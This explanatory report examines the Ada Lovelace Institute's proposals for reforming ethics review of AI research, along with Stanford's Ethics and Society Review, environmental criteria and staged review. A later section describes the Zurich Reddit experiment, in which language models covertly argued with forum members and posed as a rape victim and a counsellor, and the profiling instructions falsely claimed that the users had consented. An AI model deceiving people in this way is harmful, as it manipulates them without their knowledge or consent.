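# Mylene Petermann and co-authors' recommendations for reforming ethics review of AI research

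## The report and the gap in ethics review it describes

A research ethics committee (REC) reviews research proposals before the work starts and decides whether it may go ahead. The American equivalent is the institutional review board (IRB). These committees began in medicine to protect patients and volunteers, and universities later extended them to other subjects. They are poorly suited to AI and data science, where many projects involve no contact with patients or volunteers. A researcher may download a dataset, train a model on it and publish the result, which could harm people who are not in the data. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) examines whether ethics committees can cope with such research, and what universities, companies, funders and governments should change so that they can.

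Part of the worry is the volume and speed of AI research. The number of AI papers on one open-access repository rose from about 5,500 in 2015 to more than 34,000 in 2020. Software that generates images from text went from first research to commercial product in under a year. If a committee misses a problem in a proposal, the problem may soon appear in a product on sale.

### Authors, evidence and limits

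Five people wrote the report: Mylene Petermann and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI; Niccolò Tempini, who lectures in data studies at the University of Exeter; Kirstie Whitaker of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI; and Ismael Kherroubi Garcia, who founded Kairoi, a research governance consultancy. The Arts and Humanities Research Council, a British public funder, gave £100,000 for the work. The report is written for research ethics committees, the universities and companies that run them, and the funders, conference organisers, journal editors and policymakers who set the conditions for research.

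Petermann and co-authors reviewed the literature on ethics committees, held workshops in May 2021 with 42 members of public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. This kind of evidence is good for finding out what goes wrong in practice, but much weaker for estimating how often. The authors did not survey committees, and people who attend a workshop on research ethics presumably care about it more than most researchers do. The group of people and institutions involved is also fairly small. Of the three review processes that the report describes at length, two belong to the Turing Institute and Exeter, which helped to produce it, and two of the three reviewers whom the authors thank are also listed as participants or interviewees. Such overlap is normal in a young field, but it means that the workshops and the literature are not wholly independent sources of evidence.

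The authors state two limits. They looked only at institutions in the UK, Europe and the United States, so the findings may not hold elsewhere. There is also little literature on corporate RECs, the internal committees that companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Google have set up for their own research. Most of it comes from the companies, and the authors could not easily check what the companies claimed in print or in the workshops.

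### What an ethics committee does

A REC can approve a proposal, ask for changes or turn it down. It is meant to protect research participants and to promote ethical research that is valuable to society. The first UK committees began informally around 1966 in National Health Service hospitals and clinics, and most university committees date from after 2000. In the United States, a 1974 law made review compulsory for human-subjects research funded by the federal health department. Roughly, this is research that intervenes with living people or gathers data about them from which a researcher could identify them. In 1991, a regulation called the Common Rule extended the requirement across the federal government. The principles that committees apply come mostly from medicine. The best-known American source is the Belmont Report of 1979.

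Committees do not give every proposal the same attention. Many start with a checklist that covers whether the project involves children or another vulnerable group, and whether the researchers will deceive anyone, for instance by setting up a fake account to study right-wing communities online. If any answer is yes, the full committee reviews the application. Otherwise, one or two members may check only a few matters, such as how the researchers will store their data.

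The review usually happens once, before the project begins. The Ada Lovelace Institute report says that no further checks are necessary after approval, which is an overstatement for the United States. Under the Common Rule, as given in the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), research that needs review by a full meeting of the board must be reviewed again at least once a year. But unless the board decides otherwise, projects don't need the yearly review if they qualify for expedited review or have only data analysis left to do. Much AI research is data analysis from the start, so the report's description is roughly right for AI, even in the United States.

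### Three kinds of risk

The report separates three kinds of ethical risk that people often run together.

- **Harm to participants** comes from the way researchers carry out a study: whether they obtain informed consent, keep data private and avoid injuring anyone. Confusingly, this is what "research ethics" normally means.
- **Research integrity** concerns whether the work is honest, transparent, robust and replicable.
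- **Broader societal impact** covers the effects of research on everybody else, and on the environment, including through misuse.

Committees deal mainly with harm to participants. They may ask whether an applicant has a conflict of interest, and some hear complaints after publication, but they mostly leave research integrity to peer reviewers and whistleblowers. They generally do not assess broader societal impact. Few have the staff or authority to follow research after they approve it. Because each committee works on its own, none can notice a pattern of misuse across many projects.

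Under the Common Rule, a review board weighs the risks to participants against the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. The board can therefore count the good that a study's findings may do for society, but it does not weigh the harm they may do.

### How AI research falls outside review

The American rules show this most clearly because they are the most detailed. They require a board to examine a project only if it meets several conditions, and AI projects often don't meet at least one of them.

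The Common Rule applies to research that the federal government conducts, funds or otherwise regulates, which leaves out much of what companies do with their own money. The research must also involve a human subject, meaning a living individual *about whom* the researcher obtains information, either by dealing with that person or by using private information that identifies them. In *ESR*, a 2021 paper from Stanford University, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain that boards such as theirs apply the word "about" strictly, so they do not class a project as human-subjects research if its topic is an algorithm and not human behaviour. Private information includes things like a medical record, which a patient can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, but it does not obviously include a photograph that somebody has posted on an open website.

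A project that uses private information about identifiable people is still exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researcher records it in a form that does not readily reveal who the people are and does not try to contact or re-identify them. This exemption matters most for AI because researchers routinely train and test models on datasets that others have collected and shared. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, most current guidelines on research ethics likewise require no review for public or pre-existing datasets, and some committees also let a project through if the researchers promise to anonymise their data after collecting it. Workshop participants doubted that committees have the expertise to tell whether data is really anonymous, since combining it with another dataset can reveal who the people are.

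The last restriction is on what a board may weigh when it reviews a project. Under the rule, boards should not count the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge" gained from a study among its risks. HHS's version gives effects on public policy as an example. Bernstein and colleagues quote this clause as the root of the problem, since the system was meant to guard against risks to human subjects, not to human society. They report that most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review.

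The report's most telling example is a study that used facial recognition to infer people's sexual orientation. Because the researchers used photographs scraped from the internet, the project did not count as human-subjects research, and so it passed ethics review. The committee did not have to consider how the method might affect gay people in general, most of whom were not in the dataset, or who else might want to use it. A government that punishes homosexuality could try such software on any photograph it holds, whether or not the software is accurate. Research on recognising the faces of Uighurs, a persecuted minority in China, passed review in the same way.

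A committee saw both of these projects, and more careful reviewers working under the same rules would probably have given the same answer. This matters for the recommendations because training and money will not close a gap that comes from what committees are set up to do.

Some controversies over AI research are different. Kherroubi Garcia (2023), in a summary also titled *Looking before we leap*, describes a nonprofit healthcare provider that tested a language model to help its mental health supporters write replies. The founder claimed the experiment was exempt from informed consent. This experiment involved the people receiving the replies, and Kherroubi Garcia thinks RECs are better equipped than anyone to handle questions of that sort.

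A wider view has some support inside the American system. SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS on research protections, recommends in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards try to reduce risks to living people whom the research may expose to harm, even if those people do not count as human subjects. It accepts that concerns about boards overreaching or burdening researchers are legitimate, but argues that they do not justify ignoring such risks. The recommendation is advisory and concerns individuals whom a study may expose to harm, so it leaves the clause on long-range effects in place.

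The law has not changed since the report came out. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) confirms that research on non-identifiable data remains outside the Common Rule. It also lists as an open question for policymakers whether people have enough protection when researchers reuse their identifiable data to develop AI. The next change may loosen the rules instead. HHS is considering expanding the Common Rule's exemptions to reduce the burden on researchers and boards, and APLU (2026), an association of American public universities, lists a rule on exemptions and IRB oversight as being at the proposal stage.

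British universities have more freedom over what their ethics committees consider. The Health Research Authority coordinates committees for health research, but no single body governs those that review AI and data science. Each university can therefore largely decide for itself whether its committee looks at societal impact, so practice may vary between universities.

### The six challenges and the eight recommendations

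The Ada Lovelace Institute report sorts the difficulties into six challenges:

1. Many committees lack the time, training and expertise to judge AI and data science research.
2. The traditional principles assume a researcher who deals directly with a participant, whereas a data scientist may never know whose data is in the dataset.
3. Principles for AI exist in large numbers, but most concern building and using AI systems, few concern research, and committees apply them unevenly.
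4. Projects that span several institutions, or a university and a company, may have to satisfy several committees with different standards.
5. Committees that review a project in advance struggle to foresee harms, such as bias or misuse, that appear only later.
6. Companies disclose little about how their own committees work, which makes it hard for outsiders to trust them.

Some of these complaints are old. The report cites a 2011 survey of research on American IRBs, which found that some boards approved projects unconditionally while others approved similar ones with heavy restrictions or rejected them. AI made up little of any board's caseload at the time. Better funding or more consistent standards would therefore help with sociology as well as AI research. The mismatch with medical principles and the difficulty of foreseeing later harms are more specific to AI, though the report notes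 that ethnographers, whose projects also change as they go along, have long objected to one-off review in advance.

Petermann and co-authors still want to keep ethics committees and widen their job. Strait told Times Higher Education, in *Ethics committees ‘struggling to deal with’ AI research* (2022), that committees can play an important role if they have the right resources, expertise, incentives and frameworks. Kherroubi Garcia makes the same case on practical grounds, arguing that research governance departments have existed for decades and there is no need to start from nothing. At Stanford, Bernstein and colleagues instead built a separate panel for societal risks and left the IRB as it was, partly because a body outside the federal rules can change its methods as it learns.

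The table lists the eight recommendations. The report lists the sixth and eighth under funders, conference organisers and others in the research world, but the table classifies them by the report's detailed proposals, which are mainly requests to UK policymakers.

| No. | Recommendation | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require researchers to write a statement of their project's broader societal impact | Academic and corporate RECs |
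| 2 | Review high-risk projects at several stages instead of only at the start | Academic and corporate RECs |
| 3 | Recruit members from other disciplines, and people with experiential expertise (knowledge that comes from living with what the research concerns) | Academic and corporate RECs |
| 4 | Set up hubs that train researchers and committee members, and share knowledge between institutions | Academic and corporate research institutions |
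| 5 | Publish the criteria and process of corporate ethics review, and consult outside experts | Corporate labs |
| 6 | Develop shared principles for AI and data science research, a "Belmont 2.0" | UK policymakers and national research bodies, working with other countries |
| 7 | Reward researchers for thinking about the ethics and effects of their work | Funders, conference organisers and journal editors |
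| 8 | Put more money into ethics review, including pay for committee members | UK policymakers, with funders and institutions |

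## Asking researchers to assess harm to society

Ethics committees rarely consider how a project might affect people outside it, so the Ada Lovelace Institute wants researchers to write a societal impact statement and submit it with their ethics application.

The report is inconsistent about whether assessing societal impact should be mandatory. Its executive summary urges committees to "incentivise" researchers to think about societal impact and write down their conclusions, but the detailed recommendation says researchers "should be required" to do so as part of ethics review. The difference matters because researchers can ignore an incentive. Bernstein and colleagues make the same point about voluntary checklists and drop-in sessions, which help only the people who choose to use them. Petermann and co-authors presumably meant to recommend a requirement.

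The statement would summarise the good and bad effects researchers expect, along with known limitations and risks of misuse. Researchers might notice, for example, that their findings rest on assumptions that hold in only one part of the world, or that somebody could use the findings to worsen an existing injustice. The report also mentions military uses, discrimination and damage to the environment.

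Some researchers would struggle to find anything useful to write. One workshop participant gave the example of a more efficient way to train an image-detection model. Such a method helps everybody who trains these models, including people with bad intentions, but that is true of almost any technical improvement.

Before writing the statement, researchers would take training in identifying whom a project affects and how. Funders or committees could require this training for a grant or ethics approval. During it, researchers would consider both intended and unintended uses of their work. They would then include their answers in the ethics application, alongside factual entries such as the datasets and methods they plan to use. The report cites as models an exercise from Microsoft and the impact assessments that public bodies in Canada and the Netherlands carry out on algorithms, but notes that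 such methods are not standardised.

Committee members would need training too. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer scientists anticipate the unintended consequences of their work, discusses a similar requirement for grant applications. It concludes that applicants would need guidelines and tools, and that reviewers would have to learn to evaluate what applicants wrote. The Ada Lovelace Institute covers the training of committee members separately, in its fourth recommendation.

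### Whether a committee may reject a project

Workshop participants disagreed about what a committee should do with the statement. Some thought it should be able to turn a project down, because they expected the statements to reveal clear cases in which the risk to society is too great. Others objected that research institutions should not decide which research is appropriate based on effects it might have. They also feared that researchers would come to see committees as policing problems that had not happened.

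The harm a new AI method does to society depends largely on how other people later use it, and an ethics committee has little evidence for predicting this when a project begins. Even a committee that predicted the effects correctly would have to weigh harm to some people against benefits to others, and Petermann and co-authors concede that there is no agreed theory of the public good.

The opponents of rejection suggested a compromise in which committees would require a statement but would not have to judge its substance. For example, the researchers who used facial recognition to infer sexual orientation would have had to consider who might misuse their method, but the committee could still have approved the study, whereas a committee with the power of rejection could have refused it.

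The problem with the compromise is that people put little effort into documents that nobody judges. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) summarises earlier studies of the impact statements that AI conferences request, which found that researchers often opt out, write the minimum or dwell on the benefits. But the same paper suggests that researchers may stress the benefits because they expect reviewers to judge them. This also counts against the stronger power, because applicants have a reason not to describe risks honestly if doing so can get their applications rejected. A good process would therefore have somebody read the statements carefully without penalising applicants too heavily for honesty.

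### How Stanford's review works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is an attempt at such a process. It works through grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which does not release the money until the researchers have completed the review. Bernstein and colleagues chose this route because researchers are often looking for funding, even when their work needs no IRB review. The process has six steps:

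1. Researchers submit a statement, usually about a page long, with their grant proposal.
2. HAI reviews the proposals for merit and passes on the ones it would like to fund.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal. One comes from its broad field and another brings a different perspective, so a philosopher might join an engineer. Each writes comments and scores their concern from 1 (none) to 5 (very concerned). The researchers see the comments but not the score.
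4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry it most, and decides which can go ahead and which need a response.
5. Researchers who have to respond explain or revise their plans, by email or in a meeting. The panellists consider the response and may ask for more.
6. The ESR sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the funds.

Under Stanford University's instructions for applicants, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, researchers describe what could go wrong with each risk once the work leaves the laboratory, name a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce the risk, and explain how their own design applies that principle. Early applicants tended to name a risk and argue that it was unlikely, so Bernstein and colleagues began requiring specific countermeasures. The instructions describe the ESR as a coach, but if it cannot agree with a research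 team, HAI's leaders make the final decision.

### The AI tutoring project

The panel can get researchers to make promises about how their tools will be used. For one of the large grants, six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology wanted to build AI tutoring systems and test them online and in schools. In their statement, they wrote that the tools would help teachers achieve more and would teach on their own only where no human was available.

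The panel asked how the design would make the system more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. It also asked whether the data would cover pupils from different backgrounds, and how the team would recruit them. Finally, it asked what the system would learn. If the researchers rewarded the system for keeping pupils engaged over a long period, it might do best by concentrating on those easiest to keep engaged. Pupils from poorer families drop out more often, so the system could learn to neglect them.

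The researchers promised to design the system assuming a teacher would be in the room. A team member who specialises in education for marginalised communities would lead the work on representation, and the team would test the system with diverse groups. They responded to the risk of neglecting pupils who might drop out by saying that solving this problem was one of the project's aims and they would consult experts in educational equity. The panel accepted these answers.

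The answers vary in quality. The assumption about the teacher affects the design, and an outsider could check whether the team kept to it. But the assumption would not stop a school from buying the finished software and employing fewer teachers. The researchers also cited evidence that teachers are among the workers least likely to lose their jobs to AI, which is close to the kind of reassurance the ESR was trying to discourage. Their answer on dropouts is mostly a promise to keep working on the problem.

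Another team, which was developing a way to measure stress at work, satisfied the panel by promising to explain its privacy protections in every paper. Other developers might follow that example, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore it.

### Results from the first year

The ESR handled 41 proposals in its first year, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. The panel sent back all 6 large proposals and 10 of the seed proposals, including 3 that went through more than one round. It eventually supported every project, so the pilot provides no evidence about what happens when a panel rejects one. In 26 of the 35 seed projects, the panellists raised a risk that the researchers had left out.

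The Ada Lovelace Institute report cites a "pilot study of 41 submissions" in which 58% of submitters felt that the process had influenced their project's design. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed only the seed projects, and researchers from 23 of the 35 replied, although the report's wording suggests that the figure covers all 41 teams. The published percentages are consistent with 26 individual answers, about 15 of them yes. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, so the true share could be a minority or a large majority. The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, makes a similar mistake by applying survey results to all 16 proposals that the panel sent back, 6 of which were large grants outside the survey.

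Bernstein and colleagues also did not measure researchers' attitudes or habits before the review, so they cannot tell how much of the reported influence was due to the review. A few participants had applied for the grant because it came with an ethics review, and they were probably easier to please than most. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, an interview with the founders, Bernstein recalls expecting complaints about red tape. Everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those whose proposals had passed straight through would do so only if required.

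In interviews, four of the 16 researchers named a specific change to their project, and one of them was thinking of rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six said it was too early to name changes but expected some effect, and five reported none. The remaining researcher had already collected the data that the panel was worried about. Specific changes from a quarter of the interviewees are a decent result for a page of writing, though the study did not test whether the changes reduced any harm.

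One engineer's account suggests why it matters that somebody reads the statements. The team had a reason to spend two hours thinking up harmful uses of its technology because it knew the panel would look at the project and didn't want to be embarrassed by missing an obvious one. Researchers also asked for more guidance, such as worked examples or a training module. This supports the Ada Lovelace Institute's call for training, but Bernstein and colleagues had the impression that many of the same researchers had not spent time on the guidance they already had.

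The survey also asked whether the ESR should be able to reject "an especially ethically problematic proposal". Nobody disagreed strongly or moderately. In the interviews, 11 researchers agreed to some extent, but 5 of them wanted the panel to concentrate on helping applicants improve their plans before it rejected anyone. The doubters were mostly engineers. One feared that the panel would start to grade proposals on their benefit to society as well as their scientific merit, and another argued that worrying outcomes are a reason to study a subject. A medical researcher was unsure how much authority the ESR should have because, unlike an IRB, it would not be in serious trouble if it approved a series of harmful experiments.

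The support for a veto at Stanford concerned a single source of funding. A researcher whom the ESR turns down can look for another grant, as Bernstein and colleagues point out in response to the charge that the ESR threatens academic freedom. If a university's ethics committee could reject projects on societal grounds, its researchers would not have that option. The Stanford support is therefore weak evidence for giving ethics committees that power, which divided participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops.

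### The review since then

In a submission to the US National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in research funding. Bias came up in 80% of projects, deliberate misuse in 61%, the worsening of inequalities in 60%, erosion of privacy in 45%, and harm from faulty tools or models in 34%. These figures measure how often people raised a risk, not how likely or serious it was. Bias, for example, is a reasonable worry about almost any system that learns from data. The submission does not give the number of projects the panel declined to support.

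The paper describes a team that planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised, with the help of examples in the ESR's instructions, that others could use the tool to develop poisons. The team promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR of their own accord. The ESR then began to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

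The ESR was still running in 2026. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, which closed in August, required a one-page statement and listed the ESR's recommendations among the selection criteria. Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* call listed them too. Only 29 of 272 teams won grants in the 2025 round, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026), so a team could lose its grant over a doubtful recommendation even though the ESR has no veto. That influence may make applicants less frank with the people coaching them.

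### Environmental harm

A statement about environmental damage is of limited use to a committee that has no standard for judging it. Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshops thought committees could ask whether a project's aims justify heavy computing, and whether the researchers had chosen the most efficient way to train their model. But the institute found no framework for such decisions and doubted that many committee members had the right skills.

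Gold and Purves (2026), in *Pushing the Limits*, propose one. Both work at University College London, where Gold co-chairs the computer science ethics committee. They looked up the policies of 24 research-intensive British universities and found research ethics policies for 22. Thirteen of these mentioned the environment, but policies typically did not specify what counts as environmental harm. Gold and Purves would have committees ask four questions about each project:

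- Does it involve specialist hardware, such as the graphics processors that train AI models?
- Does it involve cloud computing, for reasons of scale or convenience?
- Does it involve algorithms that need more computing power or storage than ordinary desktop software?
- Does it involve a service that relies on any of these, such as a large language model?

A single yes would send the project to review. Gold and Purves avoid a numerical threshold because projects just above and just below it would be practically the same. But their rule would cover a very wide range of projects. Researchers in every subject now use language models, so the last question alone could send a large share of a university's research to review. Gold and Purves themselves warn that researchers may ignore criteria they find unrealistic.

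Reviewers would then check whether the application covers seven points:

- how the researchers will keep the volume of data down
- whether the technology is necessary, or a method with less computing or none would do
- how long they will store the data, and where
- whether they will use the minimum of computation
- what outside services they depend on
- what the carbon or other environmental cost will be
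- how far they will reuse existing hardware

Gold and Purves took most of this from existing guidelines and reworded it for reviewers.

To prepare, applicants would fill in a table. It pairs six of the seven points (all but the estimate of environmental cost) with six kinds of impact, such as the expansion of computing infrastructure or the disposal of materials, at three dates: now, in five years and in ten years. In each of the 108 cells, the applicant enters a plus for an increase, a minus for a decrease or a zero for no change. Gold and Purves try this on an imaginary project to build a programming tool with commercial language models. The project's data, computation and outside services all get a plus for infrastructure expansion at all three dates.

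The applicant then changes every plus to a zero and asks whether the research would still be possible. If not, the project depends on continued growth in computing, and the researchers have to justify the harm they expect. Gold and Purves accept that two people might fill in the table differently, since its purpose is to make researchers think. But a plus doesn't indicate size, so a team that trains a large model could enter the same symbol as one that sends a few thousand queries to somebody else's. To judge size, reviewers would need the estimate of environmental impact, which is hard to make when commercial services disclose too little about their own. Gold and Purves have yet to pilot the framework and hope to find universities that will.

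In England, the rules on free speech may limit what a committee can demand. The universities regulator, the Office for Students (2026), reissued its guidance in August. In the earlier version, which Gold and Purves quote, the regulator suggested that universities limit ethics review to ethical issues and not let it impose requirements about research quality or reputation. Asking whether a method is necessary comes close to asking about quality, and Gold and Purves argue that the two are hard to separate. They fear that reviewers will lose the confidence to raise concerns they should raise. Under guidance like this, an English committee that wanted to reject a project for its effects on society would have to be ready to show that its objection was ethical and not an attempt to protect the university's reputation.

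## Reviewing a project more than once, and who should do it

A societal impact statement written before an AI project starts is often a poor forecast, because nobody knows what a dataset contains or what a model can do until the team has worked with it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's second recommendation is therefore that committees should review projects again as they develop. The executive summary limits this to high-risk projects, but the detailed recommendation covers AI research in general, "particularly" high-risk research, and would cost much more to carry out.

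### The four stages

The Ada Lovelace Institute divides a project into four stages, with different checks at each:

1. **Design.** The institution checks whether new funders and partners share its values, as well as whether the arrangement is legal. It also settles whether the project needs ethics review, and whether it needs a separate assessment of, for example, its effects on human rights.
2. **Development.** The committee carries out the ordinary ethics review. It also gives the researchers somebody to contact if their aims or methods change.
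3. **Before publication.** The researchers return to the risks they named earlier and consider whether their findings have changed them or created new ones. The committee can advise them on whether to release data or code that somebody could misuse.
4. **Two to three years after publication.** The committee takes a group of projects that raised serious ethical questions and looks at how the press received them, who has cited them, and whether the good and bad effects came about.

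The last stage comes too late to change the project, so its value is in what the committee learns for future reviews. Press coverage and citations are also weak evidence of harm, since a police force that adopts a published facial recognition method, for example, has no reason to cite the paper.

Some workshop participants wanted extra reviews between these stages. The researchers and the committee would agree on milestones for each project, such as a grant application, a new partner or a change in someone's role. Reaching a milestone could trigger an interim review. At other times the team would talk informally to experts or colleagues.

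Committees could identify high-risk projects in two ways. They could consult each team and then either write a profile of the project's ethical issues or declare that it has no substantial ones. Or they could have researchers assess their own projects, as the UK Statistics Authority does with a tool that determines a project's level of risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests that the decision might depend on the project's level of risk, the researchers' training, and whether a partner's committee has already reviewed the project. Of these, only the level of risk concerns danger to the public, and a partner's approval means little if its committee also ignores societal harm.

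The report does not set a threshold for high risk. It comes closest when it mentions research that concerns protected characteristics, such as race, or that could have a large effect on society. Petermann and co-authors admit that a committee may fail to foresee some risks, and they rely on better guidance and a wider membership to reduce the problem.

### A mock application

For their workshops, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the University of Exeter and the Turing Institute wrote six mock applications to an ethics committee. In the first, researchers want to study how people spread the claim that sodium chlorite, an industrial chemical, cures illnesses such as malaria and COVID-19. People have poisoned themselves with it, and some have died.

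The team plans to collect several years of posts from Twitter, Reddit and health forums. It will not ask for consent, on the grounds that the posts are public. Software will identify the people who spread the most misinformation, and the team will try to link each person's accounts across websites. To protect these people, the researchers will replace identifying details with encrypted codes and publish only aggregate results and paraphrases.

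At the design stage, the institution would look at the project's partner, a health forum called MammaMiaHealth. The forum will supply its users' posts and data it has scraped from other sites, and it has already tried the account-linking analysis. The institution would ask how the forum obtained the data and what it hopes to do with the results. Linking the accounts of people who may be harming themselves or their children is also a good reason to class the project as high-risk.

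The ordinary review would then cover consent and anonymity. A careful committee should also notice that the researchers promise not to create tools that others could use for surveillance, yet their software, which finds particular speakers and follows them between websites, is close to being such a tool. The committee cannot yet assess the final list of forums, because the team will choose them after some preliminary work. If the team later added a forum whose members expect some privacy, it would have to go back to its contact on the committee.

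Before publication, reviewers could read the actual paraphrases and check whether entering them in a search engine brings up the original posts. They could also decide with the team whether to release the account-linking code. Two or three years later, the committee could find out whether regulators had used the findings, as the researchers hope, or whether sellers of the chemical had used them to learn which arguments persuade people.

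Most of the serious problems are visible in the original application. Later reviews would add a few worthwhile checks that nobody can do at the start, but they would not make up for a careless first review.

### Continuous review at the Turing Institute

The Turing Institute planned to go beyond review at fixed stages, using DevOps as its model. In DevOps, teams build, release and correct software in a continuous loop. Researchers would start talking to the ethics committee while still defining the project, and would keep its documentation up to date as it progressed. Reviewers would comment at several points, for instance when the team accessed open data, analysed it or prepared to publish. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. A team can't know what ethical problems publishing these records will raise until it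 has made them.

The plan needed a pool of practising researchers to act as reviewers, permanent specialist staff, and people with the authority to reject a project even after it had won funding. The authority to reject may be the hardest requirement to combine with the rest. Under the plan, committee members would become "stewards" who guide researchers through the process, but a reviewer who has spent a year helping to shape a project will find it awkward to stop it.

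One passage in the report describes the Turing's approach as already developed, while the appendix says the institute was still working on it. The report gives no results from the approach. At least one corporate committee said at the workshops that it reviews projects repeatedly, but the authors could not tell how common this was among companies.

### The Zurich experiment

An experiment on Reddit shows how much a second review might achieve and where it would have made no difference. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers used language models to argue with members of r/changemyview, a forum of about 3.8 million people who post opinions for others to challenge. The members did not know they were in a study.

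In an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers describe commenting on 1,061 posts, which they assigned at random to three methods. Some posters received a generic reply. Others received one tailored to their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. The rest received a reply from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds. After discarding deleted posts, the researchers had 478 left. Posters said that tailored replies had changed their view 18% of the time and generic replies 17%, so profiling people without their knowledge made almost no difference. The rates were 9% for the third method and 3% for ordinary human comments.

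The forum's moderators found that some of the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for the profiling model, which included the false claim that the users had given informed consent.

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on political polarisation. According to the university, the committee called this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not legally binding. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers did not tell members or moderators about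 the study until they had finished collecting data.

The researchers said in their defence that the committee had approved their approach. In *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, Ho (2025) reported for the Washington Post that they also said it had "acknowledged that prior consent was impractical". This is compatible with the university's account, since informing people "as much as possible" could mean telling them afterwards. But the advice to follow the platform's rules had no such flexibility, and the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules.

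It is less certain whether the design changed after the review. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) says it is unclear whether the committee's opinion led the team to change anything. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne magazine Pursuit, makes the more serious charge that the study went beyond the values-based arguments the committee had approved. If that is right, the researchers made the kind of change that the Ada Lovelace Institute wants researchers to report.

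A review a few weeks into the experiment would have had plenty of evidence to examine. By then, 21 of the team's 34 accounts had been shadow-banned, which means that other members could no longer see their posts. Reviewers could also have read the comments and the instructions to the profiling model. The researchers say they checked every comment for harm before posting it, so the invented rape victim must have passed their check, but somebody outside the team might well have objected.

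The committee had raised the lack of consent and the breach of the rules before the experiment began, so a second review would only have let it repeat its advice. To stop the study on those grounds, it needed the power to refuse approval.

Even that power has limits. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards. This is hard to reconcile with the formal warning that the university gave the principal investigator. If it is true, though, Zurich could hardly have stopped a former employee from posting on Reddit. It could still have refused approval in April, or withdrawn it when the researcher left. Either step could have made the study harder to publish, because the draft cites the university's approval and many journals will not publish research on people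 without one. A change of job would also be a sensible time for an interim review.

The university was reluctant to act after the experiment. When the moderators asked it to block publication, it replied that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers later decided not to publish.

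### What Zurich's rules say now

After the controversy, the university announced that the committee intended to review studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before experiments. The committee's current documents only partly reflect these plans. Before collecting data, researchers fill in a self-assessment, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026). One of its risk questions is whether the study might conflict with the norms of the community it concerns, including the internal rules of an online platform. Researchers may depart from such rules if they weigh the ethical implications and give their reasons. If they answer yes to any of the risk questions, the committee recommends, but does not require, that they apply for review.

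The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants, also lets a group of studies run for up to four years on one application. Researchers need to apply again only if a change to their plans turns a "no" on the checklist into a "yes", and they judge this for themselves.

That rule could easily miss a change like the one alleged in the Reddit study. The experiment was covert and deceptive from the start, so the answers to the questions about unwitting participants and deception would already have been yes. Adding personal profiles would not obviously have changed any other answer. A better trigger would be any substantial change to what the researchers do to people or find out about them.

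### Who sits on the committee

The moderators of r/changemyview could have told the committee in 2024 that they would refuse permission. They help researchers who approach them first, and they have a list of studies the forum has taken part in. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that the case showed how important it is to engage with communities when planning research.

The Ada Lovelace Institute calls this sort of knowledge experiential expertise, and its third recommendation is that committees recruit people who have it. They should also recruit from the social sciences, the humanities and other sciences, and consult outsiders when nobody at the institution knows the subject. At present, American boards need at least five members, including one from outside the institution. In Britain, the Economic and Social Research Council recommends at least seven members and the Health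 Research Authority recommends 18. Workshop participants said that many departmental committees have no lay members and draw from few disciplines.

A permanent committee can't include someone from every community that AI research might affect. For example, no university would have thought to appoint a Reddit moderator in advance. For projects like this one, it would make more sense to choose a reviewer from the affected community each time, much as Stanford's ESR matches its two panellists to each proposal.

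The Ada Lovelace Institute also suggests including members from legal, communications or marketing teams, who could help a committee address a wider audience. This seems risky, because part of a marketing team's job is to protect the institution's reputation, and the same report cites research showing that university committees sometimes make decisions to avoid embarrassing the institution.

A committee may recruit a wider range of people and still not listen to them. A lone member of the public, for example, may find it hard to contradict a group of professors. Petermann and co-authors recognise this problem, but leave it to future research to work out how such members can gain real influence. They insist on fair payment for members of the public and outside experts.

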